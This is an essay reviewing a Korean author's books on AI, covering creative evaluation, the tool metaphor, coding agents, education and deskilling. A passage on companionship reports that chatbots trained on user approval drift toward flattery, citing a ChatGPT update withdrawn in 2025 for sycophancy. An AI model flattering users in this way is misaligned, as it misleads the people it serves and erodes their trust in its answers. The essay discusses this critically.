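The 2024 book's most developed argument is about evaluation. An image generator can produce a thousand pictures, but somebody still has to decide which are good and when the work is finished. In Kim's view, painters enter the history of art by doing something nobody has done before, not by becoming skilled at what others already do. Other people then evaluate the work by recognising that it sets a new standard. Kim holds that AI can find only what is most common or what meets criteria that people have set.

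Read as a claim that programs cannot rank pictures, this is wrong. A developer can show people pairs of pictures, ask which they prefer, and train a network to give each picture a score *s* so that

probability of preferring A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*s*_A − *s*_B)))

If two pictures have equal scores, each should win 50 percent of the time, and a picture that scores two points higher than another should win about 88 percent of the time. The network can then score all thousand pictures and keep the one with the highest score. That picture doesn't have to be of the most common kind, since people may prefer an unusual one.

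Kim can answer this, because he accepts that AI can apply criteria that come from people, as these scores do. His case therefore depends on the new standard. If such a network had been trained in 1874 on the preferences of the jurors of the Paris Salon, the official exhibition, who had rejected much of the Impressionists' work, it would have given Claude Monet a low score. More data from the same jurors would only have made that low score more certain.

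The jurors in this example were human, and most critics and buyers of the time also failed to see a new standard in Monet, so the ability to recognise one can hardly separate all people from all machines. Kim partly accepts this. He writes that in politics, thought, art and science a few first movers achieved something and everyone else took it up, and that the first judgement always falls to humans. The "always" is a generalisation from history, and for nearly all of that history only humans could have made the judgement.

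Go is a difficult case for Kim. If a new standard is something one player introduces and others adopt, machines have introduced some, since professionals came to study and copy moves that programs select. Kim could reply that people had already fixed the criterion, as they had for the mathematical results of 2026. That reply would preserve his claim for the arts, where it is hardest to test because people may take decades to agree that a standard has changed.

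### The knife and its user

Kim compares ChatGPT to a multi-tool knife, which Koreans call a MacGyver knife after the hero of an American television series. The knife can help with many problems, but the person holding it is the one who solves them. Kim sees ChatGPT the same way and does not regard it as a control tower.

The knife comparison suited the chatbots of 2024 better than it suits the agents of 2026. A knife needs a hand for every cut, while an agent can work for hours from one instruction, choosing its own tools and deciding what to do when something fails. An agent is more like a contractor, but a contractor also works on a job that somebody else ordered, so Kim could drop the comparison and keep his claim about goals.

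A passage on programming has aged worse. Kim describes programmers who stay up all night looking for a single mistake, and says that people have to find AI's errors as well, because AI does not struggle with a problem for days, recover and grow. Coding agents now do much of this work. They run a program, read the error message, change the code and try again until the tests pass. Kim's remark about growth still partly holds. A model's connection strengths normally stay fixed while people use it, so it carries nothing it learned from one task to the next unless it keeps notes.

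Kim is more perceptive about companionship. He calls the relationship between a person and an AI nearly one-sided. If a chatbot got angry with its users, he argues, they would stop using it, so it will keep sympathising with them and trying to charm them. This argument is about incentives and needs no theory of consciousness. Companies train chatbots partly on users' approval, and people tend to approve of agreement. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update within days of releasing it because it flattered people so heavily.

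This worry fits poorly with the knife comparison in the same book, since nobody worries that a knife will try to please its owner. Kim could say that the wish to please belongs to the company that sells the chatbot. But then the company is also using the tool, and his account of a tool and its user leaves out this important second user.

### Why study at all?

The last part of the book is for teenagers who wonder why they should learn things a chatbot can tell them. According to the publisher's summary, Kim recommends mathematics, writing and memorisation. He regards mathematics as part of an expanded literacy that people now need, and writing as a way to learn to think independently. He recommends memorisation, even though facts are now easy to look up, because new ideas come from knowledge a person already has. Someone who has never heard of two facts will not notice a connection between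 them or think to ask a chatbot about it.

The publisher adds that AI has given people more to do, since they have to understand it in depth to find and correct its errors. This reason to study becomes weaker as the models improve, because they make fewer errors that an educated person can catch. A 15-year-old who studies only to check AI's work may find by 25 that AI is checking her work instead.

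Kim's other reason does not have this weakness. He thinks people have always been creative collectively. A genius's discovery is lost unless ordinary people notice it, share it and teach it to the next generation, where someone may go beyond it. He considers their part equal to the genius's, and describes studying as a way of practising humanity. On this view, a proof that a computer could produce in a second is still worth a student's time, just as it would be if a famous mathematician had produced it.

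If human uniqueness belongs to a chain of teachers and pupils, no contest between one player and one program can settle whether humans are unique. But language models might also belong to that chain, because they learn from what earlier generations wrote down and pass it on to millions of people. Kim would have to explain why they are not part of it. One possible answer, based on his argument about evaluation, is that passing something on includes deciding that it deserves to be kept.

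### From what machines lack to what people lose

By 2026 Kim was also asking how using AI affects people. The Asia Business Daily's *Gyeonggi Provincial Library to Host "Gyeonggi Humanities Salon" on May 12* announced that he would lecture on the abilities people are losing, based on his book "The Deskill Generation". The book's Korean title and publication date are unconfirmed. The notice appeared before the event, so it describes his planned topic but gives none of his evidence.

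"Deskilling" is an older term from the study of work. The American writer Harry Braverman made it central to *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974), where he argued that managers separate the planning of a job from its execution and leave workers only the execution. Kim hopes instead that people will do the planning and AI the execution. The worry about deskilling is that this division may not last, because people often learn to plan a job by doing it. For example, a writer who has never struggled with a bad paragraph may not be able to say what is wrong with one written by a chatbot.

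Plato's *Phaedrus*, the source of the chariot in Kim's 2023 slides, contains an ancient version of this worry. Socrates describes an Egyptian king who rejects writing because people will stop exercising their memories and will seem wise without being so. The king was partly right, since few people today can recite an epic, but writing also allowed kinds of thinking that memory alone could not support. To show that AI has a worse balance of losses and gains than writing, Kim would need to say which abilities are disappearing, how fast, and whether anything is replacing them.

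In June 2026 Kim told Edaily that AI amplifies the abilities people already have but does not create them. He said that the "muscles of thought" and a command of language will be what counts. Edaily's headline made the stronger claim that only people who think for themselves will survive. It used the word 딸깍, the sound of a mouse click, which is slang for getting a result at the press of a button.

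Amplification can hide deskilling. Suppose AI triples what a person can do, so that someone with a skill of 10 produces 30. If years of relying on the tool reduce her skill to 6, she still produces 18. That is more than the 10 she could once produce alone, so she may not notice the loss until she has to work without the tool. The example is hypothetical, but it illustrates why people might accept deskilling without choosing it.

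AI does more than "amplify" ability when it comes to the finished product. A person who cannot draw can now get a competent picture by asking for one, although by the same arithmetic, tripling an ability of zero would still give zero. Kim's claim is more plausible for knowing what to ask for and judging whether the result is any good, which brings him back to evaluation.

Professional Go offers a rough test, since its players have lived with superhuman programs for a decade and had as much skill to amplify as anybody. According to a bookseller's note on Jang's book, only some of them benefited, and players in general were either overwhelmed by AI or had to go along with it. The note is a short recommendation and isn't based on measurements. Go is also a contest, so a tool that makes every player stronger cannot make them all win more often. Jang still expects many other industries to go through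 what Go has since 2016.
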